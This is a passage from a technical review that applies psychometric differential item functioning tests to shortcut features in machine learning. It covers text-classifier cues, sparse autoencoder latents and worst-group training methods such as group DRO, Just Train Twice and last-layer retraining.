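The regularized versions, which penalize group effects much as the latent-class models do, gave very few false alarms, but with 500 people per group they missed the extra effect more than half the time. *Investigating Intersectionality and Interactions in Differential Item Functioning*, also a simulation study, found that the intersectional approach may be unreliable in small samples but was accurate with at least 500 people when the DIF was large.

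In real data from nearly 20,000 US students, *Traditional vs Intersectional DIF Analysis* (2024) flagged more items when it combined attributes, even after correcting for the larger number of tests. Some of these flags may reflect the separate attributes rather than their combination.

Overlapping groups create two further problems. An and Kim (2025) demonstrated both in *Beg to DIFfer* by simulating 1,000 people taking a 20-item test. First, tests that share many people tend to give the same false alarms, so Bonferroni is stricter than necessary and loses power. Second, DIF can spread from one attribute to another. When an item favored people with high incomes, most of whom were White, the Mantel-Haenszel test often found DIF by race as well. Likewise, if most long inputs came from one team, a feature that failed on long inputs could appear to fail on that team's inputs.

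An and Kim address both problems with a parametric bootstrap. They fit a model without DIF, use it to simulate new responses to the item many times, and run the same tests on each simulated dataset. The lowest p-values from these datasets show how small the lowest p-value tends to be by chance, given the actual overlap between groups. To test for spreading, they include the income effect in the simulated responses and check whether the result for race is still unusual. But the analyst must first decide that income is the source. If both attributes matter, the estimated income effect includes part of the race effect, and the test for race loses power.

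Wallin and Huang describe another approach, partial pooling, in which a model predicts the item parameters for each combination of attributes from the separate attributes, then adds a deviation specific to that combination. The fewer people a combination has, the more the model pulls its deviation toward zero. The separate effects of length and team predict an error rate of about 31% for the long second-team inputs, but the actual rate is 70%. With 200 of these inputs, the data would largely outweigh the prediction, but with a handful, the estimate could stay much too low.

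*Culturally Responsive Measurement*, a 2026 dissertation, introduces InterDIFNet, a classifier that examines all items and pairs of groups together. In simulations with ten groups, it detected over 90% of the DIF and had fewer false alarms than existing intersectional methods. It learns from examples where the DIF is known, so its accuracy depends on real DIF resembling those examples.

### Getting more from a rare group

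**Targeted labeling.** If a program can recognize members of the group without labels, it can pick 16 from a large unlabeled pool, and annotators need to label only those. This works for groups defined by recorded attributes such as length and source.

It also makes a two-stage search possible. After 16,000 random labels, the test would flag about 43 harmless groups out of 1,000, and probably the faulty one as well. Annotators could then label 58 new inputs from each flagged group, about 2,550 in all. Keeping only the groups with at least ten errors among their new inputs would find the faulty group about 75% of the time across both stages, with about a 2% chance of any false alarm. The search would take roughly 18,600 labels, compared with 58,000 for a single corrected test with slightly higher power.

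Targeted labeling depends on the program recognizing the group accurately. If only half of the 16 selected inputs belonged to the group, the expected error rate would be 15% and the power would fall from 80% to 44%. The selection must also not depend on whether the feature was right, since choosing inputs that look like errors would raise the measured error rate even in a group where the feature works normally.

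When natural examples are too scarce, someone can write new ones, have a language model write them, or edit existing inputs. The controlled JANUS audit used generated tables, which allowed long chains to make up half of only 160 questions.

This approach assumes that the feature fails on generated inputs for the same reason as on natural ones. A language model might write every rare example in a similar style, and the feature might respond to that style. Like paired questions, generated examples can't reveal a failure that nobody suspects.

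**Pooling across related features.** Suppose three features share a shortcut, and the error rate of each rises from 5% to 25% in the rare group. If their errors are otherwise independent, we can count them together. Seven rare inputs then give 21 responses, and flagging the group at four or more errors gives 81% power, about the same as testing one feature on 16 rare inputs.

| How the three features behave | Power with seven rare inputs | False alarm rate |
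|---|---|---|
| All fail, with independent errors | 81% | 1.9% |
| All fail, as exact copies of one another | 56% | 4.4% |
| Only one fails, with independent errors | 22% | 1.9% |

Pooling features therefore helps only if they fail on the same group and are not near-copies of each other. Choosing which features to pool after seeing their errors would raise the false alarm rate.

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* suggests a looser kind of pooling for groups too small to test directly. It trained language models on more than 42,000 exam items to predict an item's DIF from its text, which pools information across items with similar wording. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared. For shortcut features, a model could similarly use a description of what a detector detects to predict where it fails. Predictions this inaccurate could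 help decide which features and groups to label first, but they couldn't replace the labels.

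## Testing the features of language models: surface cues, probes and internal units

Editing inputs can produce more examples of a rare group. With a language model, it can also show whether the model uses a feature. The feature may be a surface cue, such as a negation word, or a detector that reads the network's internal activations.

### Finding surface cues automatically

UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built to find shortcuts in text classifiers, starts without a list of suspects. On MultiNLI it works in four steps:

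1. The language model GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
2. The system removes duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description.
3. A statistical test, corrected for false discoveries, checks whether each pattern goes with a label. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5, and the association must appear again in a held-out 30% of the data.
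4. The system merges patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten that score best on strength, coverage and precision.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the second step. Of the final ten, three measure how many words the premise and hypothesis share, a sign of entailment. Six detect negations or absolute words such as "never" and "always", which are signs of contradiction. The last detects hypotheses more than 1.5 times as long as the premise, a sign of the neutral label. The ten patterns therefore probably reflect about three shortcuts.

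### A screen that is half of a DIF test

A cue can correlate with a label in the data without influencing the model. UNMASK's reliance screen therefore uses training inputs that contain the cue but don't have the label it correlates with. For negation, which correlates with "contradiction", these are the neutral and entailment pairs that contain a negation word. The cue passes the screen if the model predicts "contradiction" significantly more often on these pairs than on a control group without the cue.

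In DIF terms, the item is the model's prediction of "contradiction", and the groups are the pairs with and without negation. If the control pairs also have labels other than contradiction, the screen compares the item's false alarm rate between the two groups. A full DIF test would also compare the hit rates.

Combining neutral and entailment pairs makes the matching imperfect. Suppose a model labels 10% of neutral pairs and 2% of entailments as contradictions, whether or not they contain negation. In MultiNLI, 57% of the exceptions to the negation cue are neutral, compared with about half of the other non-contradictions. The model would then predict "contradiction" on 6.5% of the exceptions and 6.0% of the controls without using negation. That difference is small, but if 90% of a cue's exceptions were neutral, the rates would be 9.2% and 6.0%. Matching on each of the three labels separately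 would remove the problem.

Running the screen on training data is also risky. The BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues fitted nearly every training pair, so a screen on those pairs would have had almost no errors to compare. In UNMASK, all ten cues still passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa.

### Why a cue tends to produce uniform DIF

A model that relies on negation predicts "contradiction" more readily whatever the true label, so the difference between groups has the same direction among positives and negatives. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive a precise version of this pattern. They assume that the cue and the relevant content of a text are independent once the label is fixed, and that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. With f*(x) for the probability of a positive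 label given the relevant content alone, and s for the value of the cue:

ln(odds the model gives) = ln(odds from f*(x)) + λ(s)

λ(s) = ln [P(s | positive) / P(s | negative)]

The cue adds the same amount to the log odds for every input, as in uniform DIF, with the relevant content in place of the trait. In MultiNLI, a negation word appears in about 16% of contradictions and 2.6% of other pairs, so it multiplies the odds of contradiction by about six. If the content of a pair supports a 20% probability of contradiction, the model would assign a probability of 61% with a negation word and 18% without one.

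Matton and colleagues use this result to reduce the effect of a known cue without retraining the model. A language model rewrites each input once for every value of the cue, and the method averages the predictions for these versions. An equally weighted average ranks the inputs in the same order as f*(x), but its probabilities can be wrong. In the example, it is about 40% instead of 20%. In tests on six language models, a version that chooses between equal and estimated weights did better than other methods that need no retraining.

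### What removing the cue adds

UNMASK tests whether the classifier depends on a cue by editing inputs to remove it. GPT-4o rewrites each input without the cue while keeping the relationship between the sentences. Code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being given the intended label. UNMASK then measures the change in the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue. It counts the cue as verified if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

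These are five of the ten cues:

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Inputs edited | Average change, BERT | Verified on BERT | Verified on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Long hypothesis | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
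| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | No | No |

In total, Ravuru and Srivastava verified nine cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and got the same results in three training runs. Both models learned from the same data, so no statistic of the data could have shown this difference, and the reliance screen did not show it either. Inputs where a cue misleads may be harder for other reasons, and comparing two versions of the same input rules out most of them.

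Removing the cue in the last row lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing negation did. The drop was not significant because 27 edited inputs were too few, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had a power of 0.34. The result is therefore weaker evidence than they suggest for their claim that a model may not use a strong association in the data.

The edits can also exaggerate an effect. A reviewer who checked 50 of the edited MultiNLI pairs found that five no longer clearly had the original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If the right answer changed in a tenth of the edits and BERT's probability fell by 50 points on those, they alone would lower the average by five points, which is above the three-point threshold. When an input contains several cues, GPT-4o's edit is also meant to remove all of them at once, so the measured change is an upper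 limit on what each contributes.

### Whether the model should use the cue

Verifying a cue shows that the model uses it, but not that the cue is a shortcut. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the cue with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But insulting someone is part of what makes a comment toxic, so the model may be right to use these words.

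For two sets of film reviews, UNMASK proposed cues such as "superb" and "terrible", and edits verified none of the 13 it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct outcome because sentiment words express what the task measures. The same argument would apply to insults in CivilComments, but edits did verify those as cues, so edits can't be used to determine whether a cue belongs to the task.

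In psychometrics, the experts who review flagged items make that decision, as with the medical school question on childhood illnesses. They judge what the test is for, and UNMASK has no equivalent step.

The reviewers, by contrast, can suggest that the word "tip" caused the trouble in the restaurant question but can't easily confirm it. That would require giving a reworded question to new students, since the first group would remember the original. Researchers can test the same classifier on both versions, because the first doesn't affect its output on the second. A complete run of discovery and editing on MultiNLI cost less than ten dollars in language model fees. The two approaches would work well together, with edits to identify the cause and a person to decide whether it matters.

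### What the cues are good for

If the cues are real shortcuts, discouraging a model from using them should improve its accuracy on inputs where they mislead. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, though only half are entailments. After ordinary training, BERT scored 52.4% because it called nearly every pair an entailment. The best method that used the verified cues raised its score to 65.0%, but BERT still got most non-entailments wrong in two of the three types of sentence pair. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about four points.

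On CivilComments, six of the ten cues contained words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations. They covered six of the eight identities that annotators had marked by hand, missing only "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues to define groups and retrained only the last layer of each model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with the hand-marked identities, so the automatically discovered groups worked about as well.

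As with planted slices, these successes mostly involve shortcuts that researchers already knew about.

Reward models score a language model's responses during its training. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery steps on RewardBench2, a reward-model benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. On its safety questions, a refusal phrase after a request for personal information was associated with the preferred response (odds ratio 161), though refusing may simply be the right response to such a request. In another part of the benchmark, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). They did not test a reward model, so these results describe only the data.

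### Detectors inside the network

UNMASK can find only cues that a line of code can check, so it misses properties such as sarcasm. A detector inside the network may capture these properties. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called the token's activation.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations with known labels. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and gives a positive result if the total is high enough.

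A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites the activation a as a longer list f in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

f = σ(W<sub>enc</sub> a + b<sub>enc</sub>)

â = W<sub>dec</sub> f + b<sub>dec</sub>

The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction â as close to a as possible while keeping few entries of f active. Each entry of f is called a latent, and it fires when its value is above zero. Researchers usually work out what a latent detects by reading the texts on which it fires, so they don't see the inputs it misses.

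Probes can fail on particular groups in the same way as word rules. Wang, Dong and colleagues studied detectors of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as facts, in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025). They sorted factual questions into five groups by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. All the detectors they tested on two open-weight models, including linear probes, got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

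Wang and colleagues measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random false answer a higher score than a random true one. The AUROC depends only on the distributions of scores for false and true answers, so if a detector satisfied measurement invariance with the true label as the trait, its AUROC would be the same in all five groups, apart from chance. The decline is therefore evidence of DIF, although they did not run a DIF test. Equal AUROCs would not have ruled DIF out, because a detector could score all answers in one group higher by the same amount without changing that group's AUROC.

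### Latents that stay silent

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a failure specific to sparse autoencoders. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent seems to be a good detector of words that begin with S, but it does not fire on "short". A different latent, for variants of "short", fires instead.

They call this feature absorption and trace it to the pressure to keep few latents active. Representing "short" accurately would take two latents, one for the first letter and one for the word. The autoencoder can get an equally good reconstruction with one by building the first-letter information into the "short" latent and leaving the general first-letter latent off.

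Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation. One property was present in 25% of inputs, and a second, present in 5%, occurred only together with the first. Separate latents for the two would fire 0.30 times per input on average, while absorption lowers this to 0.25. The trained autoencoder learned absorption, and its latent for the first property fired on 100% of the inputs that had only that property and 0% of those that had both. When the two properties occurred independently, each latent worked correctly.

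The autoencoder still encodes the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Switching it off no longer had this effect once they had removed just the first-letter component from the latent.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues count the words for which none of the main latents for a letter fires, a linear probe still identifies the letter, and one other latent clearly carries the information. The absorption rate is that count divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on seven of ten words beginning with S, while other latents fire on "short", "small" and "sound", so the rate is 30%. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and it was more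 common in those with more latents or fewer active at once.

They think their measure underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several others share the information. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, extends the measure to both cases. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies absorption tests to families of concepts as well as first letters.

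*SAEBench* also includes a test for removing spurious correlations, which is relevant to shortcut features. It trains a probe on biased data, for instance where all doctors are male, and checks whether switching off the latents for gender removes the bias. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score can fall as an autoencoder trains, which would mean, if the score were valid, that training makes the autoencoder worse. He concludes that nobody should use this test to evaluate autoencoders. He did not audit the absorption measure.

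### When one latent replaces several

Absorption can also run the other way, with one general latent replacing several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this saves the autoencoder effort. Suppose k related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, are active together. Each consists of a shared part and an individual part of size α, and every active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost λk and reconstruct the input perfectly. A single shared latent costs only λ but loses the individual parts, which adds an error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

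λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With only one concept active, the loss is λ for the separate latent and λ + α² for the shared one, so the separate latent always gives the lower loss. This fits the "short" example, where each token is a single word. With several concepts active, merging them into a shared latent gives the lower loss if λ is high enough. A rare concept could then have no latent of its own, and nobody could find its inputs by looking for one.

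The formula predicted the outcome to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings. The evidence from a real language model is less direct because it consists of correlations across families of words.

### How many latents miss what they seem to detect

First letters are convenient to study but may not be typical concepts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents for many kinds of concepts. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent.

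Of 1,347 easily interpretable latents, 82 fired on half or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. With only ten texts, a latent that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 50% or lower about 3% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore fire more reliably than their scores suggest, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the 23.

Bad examples also don't explain why some texts failed to activate a latent. Human judges rated 79% of those texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

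The result does not cover rare concepts. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and this filter and another reduced the initial 10,000 latents to 2,061. Their score is also an overall hit rate, so a latent that misses a random 5% of suitable texts scores the same as one that misses every text in a particular group making up 5% of them.

### New combinations of concepts

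The extreme case of a rare group is a combination that never occurs in the training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, simulated this case using activations that represented many concepts with fewer numbers than there were concepts. In their simplest illustration, the first concept occurs in training only with the second, so a detector for the first can succeed there by tracking the second. The test pairs the first concept with a third instead.

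Linear probes that worked well on familiar combinations of concepts did much worse on new ones, and autoencoder latents did not consistently do better. The task was solvable, since a slower method that searches for the best sparse description of each input was right on about 97% of new combinations when it was given the true directions of the concepts. With up to 500 concepts, this method scored 92% when it had to learn the directions, compared with 83% for the probe. With thousands of concepts, it did worse than the probe.

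Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the directions that autoencoders learn. Applying the slower method to an autoencoder's own directions hardly helped.

They could show this failure only in simulated data, because testing new combinations in natural text would require a dataset that deliberately leaves some combinations out of training, and they know of no public one. They also tested the methods on real activations from two language models, but with familiar kinds of text. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on the activations averaged 95.6% across eight datasets, and probes on autoencoder latents averaged 94.6%.

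### A DIF test of one latent

Suppose a latent fires on 95% of 1,980 different words that begin with S and on none of another 20. Its overall hit rate is 94%, so the failure is as hard to see as the one in the 10,000-input example. A DIF test could expose it, but the test needs a label for the property that does not come from the latent, a way to define the groups, and enough inputs with the property in each group.

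First letters are easy to label because a program can check them. For a latent that seems to detect harmful requests, people would have to label both requests that activate it and requests that don't. Labeling only those that activate it would not reveal the harmful requests it misses.

The groups are harder to define because absorbed words may have nothing in common in spelling or meaning. But in absorption another latent fires when the main one does not, so the activity of each other latent can define a group. In a logistic regression with the first letter as the trait, absorption would appear as a large negative group-by-trait term. If the main latent never fires in the group, the estimate has no finite value, so it is better to compare hit rates directly.

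An autoencoder with 16,000 latents gives about 16,000 possible groups, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to about 0.000003. A latent that normally misses 5% of S-words would miss five independent ones in a row with a probability of 0.0000003. Five missed words in a group would therefore be enough for a significant result, and the 20 absorbed words would be easy to detect if one other latent covered them all.

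If each absorbed word has its own latent, no group contains five different words. For example, the "short" latent fires only on variants of that word. Testing "short" in a thousand sentences would show that the main latent misses it, but not whether the main latent misses other words. Every word in such a group also has the property, so only the hit rate can be compared.

Training also keeps only a few of an autoencoder's latents active at once, so a latent may be inactive on a complicated sentence only because many others activate more strongly. This violates the independence assumption of item response theory, so estimating the trait from the other latents would be unreliable.

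When a test flags a latent for missing a property on some inputs, a linear probe can help find the cause. If the probe detects the property on those inputs, the activation contains the information and the autoencoder is at fault. If the probe misses it too, the model itself may not represent the property there.

A brief search of research preprints found no published DIF test of a probe or a latent, though it could have missed one. The closest result was in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which examines why probes trained on latents do badly when the type of text changes. Removing latents that looked spurious from their descriptions helped, but the paper concludes that these were not the main cause. Its other explanation is that the remaining latents, although relevant to the task, respond differently to the new texts. A DIF test with the two types of text as groups could check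 this for each latent.

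## Training for the worst group, and what psychometrics does instead

After flagging a feature, machine learning researchers usually retrain the model so that it does better on its worst group. Psychometricians instead change the test by dropping the flagged item, rewriting it, or scoring it differently in each group.

To compare these options, suppose a model for the 10,000-input task has two features, a shortcut and a sound feature. The shortcut is right on 95% of common inputs and 30% of rare ones. The sound feature is right on 85% of inputs in both groups, and the two features' errors are independent within each group. When the features disagree, the model can follow only one. Ordinary training favors the shortcut, which is right on 93.7% of all inputs, so the model is right on only 30% of the rare ones.

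### Group DRO

The method of Sagawa and colleagues is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It gives each group g a weight q<sub>g</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1, and aims to

minimize over models: max over weights of Σ q<sub>g</sub> × (average loss in group g)

The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this is the same as minimizing the worst group's loss. The weights make it possible to approach that goal gradually. Each step updates them by the rule

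new weight of g ∝ old weight of g × exp(η × loss in g)

where η is a step size. The step then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

In the example, let the losses be the error rates, set η to 1, and start with the groups' shares of the data. While the model follows the shortcut, one update gives

common: 0.98 × e<sup>0.05</sup> = 1.030

rare: 0.02 × e<sup>0.70</sup> = 0.040

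After rescaling, the weights are 0.962 and 0.038, so the rare group's weight has almost doubled. After four updates it is 0.215. Following the shortcut then has a weighted error of 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the sound feature, so the model switches. Both groups now have an error rate of 15%, and the weights stop changing. (Real training uses a smooth loss and many smaller steps.)

Accuracy rose from 30% to 85% on rare inputs but fell from 95% to 85% on common ones. The procedure used only information about which inputs were rare, and it reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut without identifying the shortcut.

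Sagawa and colleagues found smaller tradeoffs on real data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
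| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

These results depend on strong regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. When BERT fitted nearly every training pair in MultiNLI, no group had enough loss left to change the weights much. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%, barely better than ordinary training. Stopping training early raised it to 77.7%.

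Fixed weights were less reliable. Weighting each group in inverse proportion to its size improved worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, but on MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

### Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

Two later methods, from 2021 and 2022, need fewer group labels than group DRO. Newer papers use all three mainly as baselines.

*Just Train Twice* replaces the group labels with a model's own errors. It first trains a model with ordinary training, stopping early because a fully trained model might make no errors on its training data, and collects the training inputs that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those inputs λ times. Across four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO,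 and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

In the example, the first model follows the shortcut and makes 630 errors, 140 of them on rare inputs. Counting each of the 630 misclassified inputs three times gives the shortcut a weighted error of 16.8%, compared with 15% for the sound feature, so the second model switches to the sound feature. However, the method also penalizes a feature for ordinary mistakes. If there were no rare group, and one feature were right on 95% of inputs and the other on 85%, counting the first model's errors four times would make the second model use the worse feature. Choosing λ well therefore requires some way to check whether the worst group has improved.

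Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts from a different observation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a model on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. The model's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The model had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight.

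DFR therefore keeps the network and retrains only its last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction. This amounts to a logistic regression. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the retraining requires a small dataset in which the groups are balanced.

The two-feature example shows why balancing works. In the original data, the shortcut's response changes the log odds of a positive label by ln(0.937/0.063), or 2.70, and the sound feature's response changes them by 1.73, so the prediction follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. In a dataset with equal numbers of common and rare inputs, the shortcut is right only 62.5% of the time. Its contribution falls to 0.51, so the prediction follows the sound feature instead.

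DFR can't give weight to a feature the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images with a simple digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, they could not reliably tell from the network's features whether the photograph showed a car or a truck.

### Group labels used to choose settings

*Just Train Twice* uses no group labels in training, but it chooses λ and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, a separate set of inputs that do have group labels. The paper itself calls these labels essential. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, show what happens without them:

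| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | *Just Train Twice*, group labels choose settings | *Just Train Twice*, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 86.7% | 71.2% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 81.1% | 48.3% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 69.3% | 51.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 72.6% | 65.1% |

Without group labels, the method did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. The results with labels come from the original paper and the others from a new implementation, so some of the difference may have causes other than the missing labels.

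*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods that aim to improve performance on the worst group without group labels on the training data. Ten of them still use group labels on validation data, either to choose settings or to fit part of the model.

These labels would be unnecessary if researchers could predict a model's accuracy on a group from unlabeled inputs. Some methods try to do this, for example by counting how often the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

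For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert (a set of chest X-rays), the test inputs came from the worst group. The ten methods' rank correlations averaged 0.059 on Waterbirds, 0.042 on CelebA and −0.248 on CheXpert, compared with 0.746 on one set of artificially corrupted images. The best method on Waterbirds reached 0.825 there but −0.752 on CheXpert, so success on one dataset did not reliably predict success on another.

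Small groups alone do not seem to explain the failure. When Yu and colleagues divided a different image dataset by type of object, without a strong shortcut, five of the methods averaged between 0.64 and 0.79. The same five averaged 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. The researchers suggest that models are overconfident where a shortcut fails. A model that associates blond hair with women can be very confident that a blond man isn't blond, so its confidence score doesn't reveal the mistake.

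### MARLA, ProME and SCER

Gourabathina and colleagues designed their own method, MARLA, to work without any group labels:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. Give each of the remaining inputs a weight proportional to exp(γ × (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the true label and γ is a setting.
3. Find the few directions in the embedding along which these weighted inputs vary most.
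4. Learn a correction to the model's output that depends only on those directions.

MARLA's settings were chosen by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only ordinary class labels. Its worst-group accuracies were 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA, far above those from ordinary training. On MultiNLI it reached 69.7%, a gain of only 3.3 points. Mislabeled inputs are a risk because a good model gives their recorded labels a low probability, and MARLA then gives those inputs a high weight.

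ProME measures how much more closely each training input resembles its own class than the other class. It splits the inputs at the median of this measure and treats the halves as two environments for a variant of invariant risk minimization. Finally, it retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the model, using validation data with group labels, and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments.

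The final step seems to matter most on Waterbirds, where it raised the worst-group accuracies of four variants of the method from 69.0–81.2% to 90.3–91.6%. Retraining the last layer on a balanced part of the training data instead gave only 73.8%, probably because the smallest training group has 56 images. ProME's results therefore support using a few group labels more strongly than they support doing without them.

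*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, SCER, that is closer to a DIF test. SCER compares the average embeddings of inputs with the same label but different backgrounds. It penalizes a classifier for relying on directions in which these averages differ, and rewards it for relying on directions that separate the labels within one background. Like a DIF test, it holds the label fixed, but it uses the differences to change the model instead of reporting them.

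| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 90.7% | 64.9% |
| MARLA | None | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| SCER | All training inputs | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| ProME | Validation inputs | | 93.1% |

The figures for ordinary training come from *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Other papers report worst-group accuracies from 62.6% to 74.9% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, so differences of two or three points between methods from different papers mean little.

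### When the rare group itself changes

All these methods assume that the rare inputs available for training or validation resemble those the model will receive later, which is risky for a group with 56 images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to allow for changes within groups. Before each update, the method moves an input's embedding in a direction that increases the loss, by at most ε/√n, where n is the size of the group and ε is a setting. Smaller groups therefore get more protection.

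They tested it by changing the rare group in CelebA so that none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses and all of those in the test data did.

| Method | Worst group, original CelebA | Worst group, changed CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE, a rival method that starts with a group-balanced subset and gradually adds more data, did best on the original dataset but lost 34.7 points when the data changed, compared with 18.3 for the hierarchical method. Group DRO lost only 2.4 points under a milder change on Waterbirds, from waterfowl in training to seabirds in testing, after the researchers corrected some wrong labels.

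DIF tests have the same weakness, because no test on this training data could reveal a feature that fails only on blond men with glasses.

### Dropping, rewriting or rescoring an item

Psychometric remedies start from a named item, so someone can decide whether the item should stay, as the Czech medical faculty did with its question about childhood illnesses. Group DRO has no such step, so it would also reduce a model's reliance on a legitimate feature if that lowered the worst group's loss.

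**Dropping the item** is the simplest remedy, but it makes a test less precise. If a test has 20 equally good items and a reliability of 0.80, dropping five lowers the reliability to 0.75. In the two-feature example, dropping the shortcut leaves only the sound feature, which gives 85% accuracy in both groups. Group DRO gives the same result, including the 10-point loss on common inputs.

A rule that looks for negation words is easy to delete, but a feature is harder to remove from a neural network because other features may carry the same information. In the five-feature example, dropping one shortcut would leave two others that fail on the same inputs.

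**Rewriting the item.** The restaurant question could ask for 15% of 40 dollars without mentioning a tip. A negation detector could check whether the hypothesis denies something in the premise, instead of just looking for "nobody". If the new detector were right on 90% of inputs in both groups, accuracy would fall five points on common inputs and rise 60 points on rare ones. But a rewritten item needs a new DIF test because it may fail on other inputs. Nobody can directly rewrite a feature that a network has learned, so the nearest equivalent is to retrain the network on edited examples.

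**Letting the parameters differ by group.** Under partial invariance, the faulty item stays in the test but gets a separate difficulty or discrimination for each group. A wrong answer to the tip question would then lower a language learner's estimated ability less than a native speaker's.

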